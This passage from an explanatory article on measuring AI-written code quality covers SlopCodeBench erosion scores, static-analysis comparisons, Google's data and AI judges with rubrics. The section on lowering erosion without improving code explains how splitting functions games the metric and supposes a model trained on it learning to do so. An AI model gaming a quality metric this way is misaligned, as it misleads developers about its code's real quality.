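| GPT-5.5, ordinary prompt | 0.32 | 0.49 | 14.8% |
| GPT-5.5, clean-code prompt | 0.21 | 0.21 | 9.2% |

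The comparison with open-source code isn't entirely fair, because people and agents wrote different programs and many of the repositories are mature projects. The researchers also based some of the 137 patterns on wasteful code they had seen from agents, so the rules target agents' habits more than people's. A high verbosity score isn't always a fault. The popular machine-learning library transformers scores 0.45, about the same as the average agent, because its developers keep a separate implementation for each family of models.

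Orlanski and colleagues also report that erosion grew five times as fast per step in agents' programs as in the repositories. That ratio doesn't mean much, because a step for an agent was a whole new set of requirements, while a step for a repository was the gap between two commits (saved changes) that the researchers had sampled from its history.

The clean-code prompt forbade oversized functions, heavy nesting and long chains of conditions, which are close to what erosion measures. It brought GPT-5.5's erosion well below the average for the repositories, but the number of stages GPT-5.5 fully passed fell from 29 to 18. The number fell less for GPT-5.4 and did not drop for GPT-5.3 Codex, so it is unclear how much the prompt reduces correctness. In most cases, the code started out cleaner and then got worse at about the same rate as it did without the prompt.

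Agents did hardly any worse at the next stage when their code was more eroded, although they should have if erosion measures how hard a program is to change. Erosion had a correlation of −0.02 with the next stage's test results and 0.17 with its cost. The number of lines predicted both better, with correlations of −0.21 and 0.50. This is strong evidence that erosion doesn't predict whether these agents will succeed at the next change. It may still predict how much trouble a person would have, but nobody tested this by asking people to extend the programs.

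The scores also rank models differently from METR's maintainers, who thought GPT-5 wrote much worse code than the Anthropic models. In SlopCodeBench, GPT-5.5 has the lowest erosion, and the four Anthropic models score between 0.70 and 0.76. OpenAI's models may have improved, since the older GPT-5.2 Codex scored 0.73. Or the maintainers may have objected to things that erosion doesn't measure, such as ignoring a project's conventions. Both companies have released stronger models since these tests.

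### Lowering erosion without improving the code

Suppose a program has one 100-line function with a complexity of 19, and four 25-line functions with a complexity of 5 each.

- The large function has a mass of 19 × √100 = 190.
- The four small ones have a combined mass of 4 × 5 × √25 = 100.
- Erosion is 190/290, or about 0.66.

A programmer now splits the large function into two, each with 50 lines and 9 of the 18 decisions. Complexity is the number of decisions plus one, so each function has a complexity of 10. Neither is above the limit of 10, so erosion falls to 0, although the program makes the same decisions in the same order. If somebody later adds one condition to either function, its complexity becomes 11 and erosion jumps to about 0.31.

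Erosion is 0 whether or not the cut improves the code. The cut helps if one half calculates the price of the goods, the other calculates the delivery charge, and little passes between them, because the next programmer can change one without reading the other. But if the cut falls in the middle of a calculation and the second half needs a dozen values from the first, she has to read both functions to understand what used to be in one place.

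Removing the limit wouldn't solve the problem, because splitting the function also lowers the program's total mass. Two functions of 50 lines have less mass than one of 100, so the total falls from 290 to about 241. The agents in SlopCodeBench never saw their scores and had no reason to split functions for this purpose. If a developer used erosion as a reward in training, a model could learn to split every function just before it reached the limit.

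### Do rules made for human code work on AI-written code?

Static analysis checks a program automatically without running it. Its rules come from decades of experience with human-written code, and several studies in 2026 applied them to AI-written code.

In *What is the Difference Between Me and You?*, Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo (2026) had AI models write new versions of 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C from each function's description and signature (its name and inputs). The AI versions were about half as long and scored higher on the Maintainability Index, by 7.9 points in Python. But halving the number of lines raises the index by about 6.6 points by itself. Improta and colleagues suspect that the models wrote less because they left out error handling and unusual cases. Nobody tested whether the functions worked, so some may have been short because they were incomplete.

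The warnings are also hard to compare. Nearly half of those for human-written Python came from one rule against using parts of a class that its author has marked as internal. Programmers in open-source projects often use these parts deliberately. Without that rule, the human total drops from about 429,000 to 227,000, compared with 185,000 for ChatGPT and 575,000 for the model Qwen2.5-Coder.

In the Python code from all three AI models, the most common warning was that a function never used one of its inputs. In human code, an unused input may be a harmless leftover from an earlier version. The warning could be more serious in the AI-written code, because the researchers had specified the inputs and an unused one may mean that the model ignored part of the task. A missing check on the user's input may not trigger any warning. Improta and colleagues advise reviewers of AI-written code to worry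 less about complexity and look for what is missing.

Most of these results come from old or fairly small models, including GPT-3.5. The researchers also tested Claude Opus 4.8 on 600 tasks where the earlier models had done badly. Its functions were almost as long as the human ones in Python and Java, and its code triggered 933 warnings, compared with 947 for the human code. The claim that AI writes unusually short and simple functions seems out of date. Claude's code was still weaker on security, with warnings in 30.2 percent of its solutions, compared with 22.7 percent of the human ones.

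Even among AI-written programs, the ranking can depend on how an evaluator counts. In *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*, Da Mota (2026) asked three tools that build whole applications from a description for the same wildlife-tracking app. Each tool built the app three times, and Da Mota checked the results with SonarQube.

| Tool | Lines | Warnings | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Estimated repair time |
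|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 17,081 | 390 | 22.8 | 3,771 minutes |
| v0 | 27,583 | 254 | 9.2 | 941 minutes |
| Replit | 48,411 | 463 | 9.6 | 1,688 minutes |

v0 comes first on all three measures of warnings and repairs, so nobody has to choose between them to prefer it. The order of the other two depends on the measure. Replit has the most warnings, but Lovable has more than twice as many per line. Replit benefits from its own repetition here, because about 60 percent of its lines were duplicates and every extra line lowers the rate.

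A single rule, against using outdated functions, produced 204 of Lovable's 390 warnings. Without that rule, Lovable would have the fewest warnings of the three. The results also varied a lot between attempts. One of Lovable's apps had 59 warnings, while the other two had more than 160 each. Three attempts per tool are too few to say which tool is generally better.

Google's data give a better idea of which rules matter, because Tran and colleagues could also see how much computing the code used. AI-written C++ had 1.39 times as many warnings per line about needless copying and memory use as human-written C++. Over the year, computing use grew to 1.31 times its starting level for functions that were mostly AI-written and to 1.25 times for human-written ones. This was not an experiment, so other differences between the functions may have contributed. The comparison still makes these warnings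 more credible than ones that nobody has checked against any consequence.

Warnings in another category, "interface and coupling burden", were 1.15 times as common in AI-written code. About 99 percent of them came from checks such as whether a file lists the right other files to include, rather than from the tangled design that the name suggests. Those checks catch a much smaller problem than the one Parnas had in mind.

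AI-written and human-written functions at Google had the same median complexity, 3. This need not conflict with SlopCodeBench's results, because its erosion measure detects a few enormous functions, which barely affect a median. People had also reviewed Google's code, and often edited it, before it was merged.

A fairer comparison would have agents and people make the same change to the same program. Coppola, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt*, plan to do this by having agents redo old fixes from large open-source projects. They will use only fixes from before 2021 so that the human fixes contain no AI-written code.

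### AI models as judges

A language model can attempt judgements that static analysis can't make, such as whether a name is misleading or a function does two unrelated jobs. The model usually gets the task, the code and a rubric, which is a list of criteria, and decides whether the code meets each one. The results add up to a score.

In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team tested this on web pages. AI judges scored eight models' answers to 671 requests, using screenshots, the source code and a checklist that averaged 26 items per task. The better of two judges ranked the models almost as people did, with a Kendall correlation of 0.79. This means that the judge and the people agreed on which model was better in 25 of the 28 pairs of models.

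The judges did much worse on single answers, agreeing with people in only 34 to 41 percent of 15,698 head-to-head comparisons. Random guessing would agree about half the time if every comparison had a winner, so ties presumably count as a separate result. The judge that ranked the models more accurately was less accurate on single comparisons. Errors on individual answers can cancel out over 671 tasks, so an AI judge may be good enough to compare two models but not to decide whether a particular change should go into a project.

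The two judges ranked the models almost identically, with a correlation of at least 0.93. They agreed with each other more than either agreed with people, and both were Qwen models that may miss the same problems. Their scores are repeatable but not necessarily valid. A stricter prompt lowered the scores without changing the ranking, so a score of 80 from such a judge means little by itself.

A study of another kind of task shows how an agreement rate can mislead. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, had an AI judge assess 450 attempts by agents to do jobs on a simulated phone, such as updating contacts. The judge agreed with the human labels 72 percent of the time, but only 53 percent of the attempts it passed were successful, and it wrongly failed 17 percent of the successful ones. These figures imply that about 31 percent of attempts succeeded, so a judge that failed every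 attempt would have been right 69 percent of the time.

Agreement rose to 98 percent when a program compared exact details, such as names and identification numbers, and the model judged only flexible parts, such as the wording of a message. The same division makes sense for code. Tests can check the 95-euro total, and the model can judge whether the next programmer will understand how the shop's code calculates it.

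AI judges can also judge code by how it looks instead of what it does, as the Qwen team's did when they rewarded ever longer code. A judge that only reads code could also have given the Claude-written C compiler credit for an optimisation that didn't seem to optimise anything. With the Qwen team's browser-based judge, a program carries out a planned series of clicks and key presses, and the judge sees the results. When the team used this judge to select training examples, the resulting model's score from human evaluators rose from 78 to 84. But clicking through a page doesn't show how well its code is organised, so this method doesn't help much with design quality.

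### Whose criteria a rubric contains

An AI judge's scores depend on the items people chose for its rubric, even though the judge may seem impartial because it has no stake in the project. In the Qwen team's checklists, 37.7 percent of the items concern what the page does and 7.2 percent concern technical matters. If all items have equal weight, function counts about five times as much as technical quality. That balance is sensible for someone who needs a working page quickly but poor for someone who has to maintain it for years.

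The Qwen team found that rubrics helped human evaluators agree with one another, partly by making them less inclined to favour pages that looked impressive but didn't work. The evaluators may have agreed more because they were all applying the rubric's criteria instead of their own, so the finding doesn't show that they had come to want the same things.

FrontierCode's criteria come from maintainers, so they have a better claim to represent the people whose judgement matters. Even so, METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the changes that their own projects had merged. An AI judge can apply one maintainer's criteria consistently, but a colleague might have written different criteria for the same task. METR also expects that maintainers' standards may shift as agents write and review more of the code, and a fixed rubric would not reflect that shift.

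A rubric's advantage is that people can read it and argue about each item. A rubric for the web shop might require the discount's threshold to appear in only one place, and version B would fail that requirement. An owner whose discount ends on Sunday could remove that item and require the code to be ready by Friday. The same AI judge could then apply the new rubric just as consistently and prefer version B.
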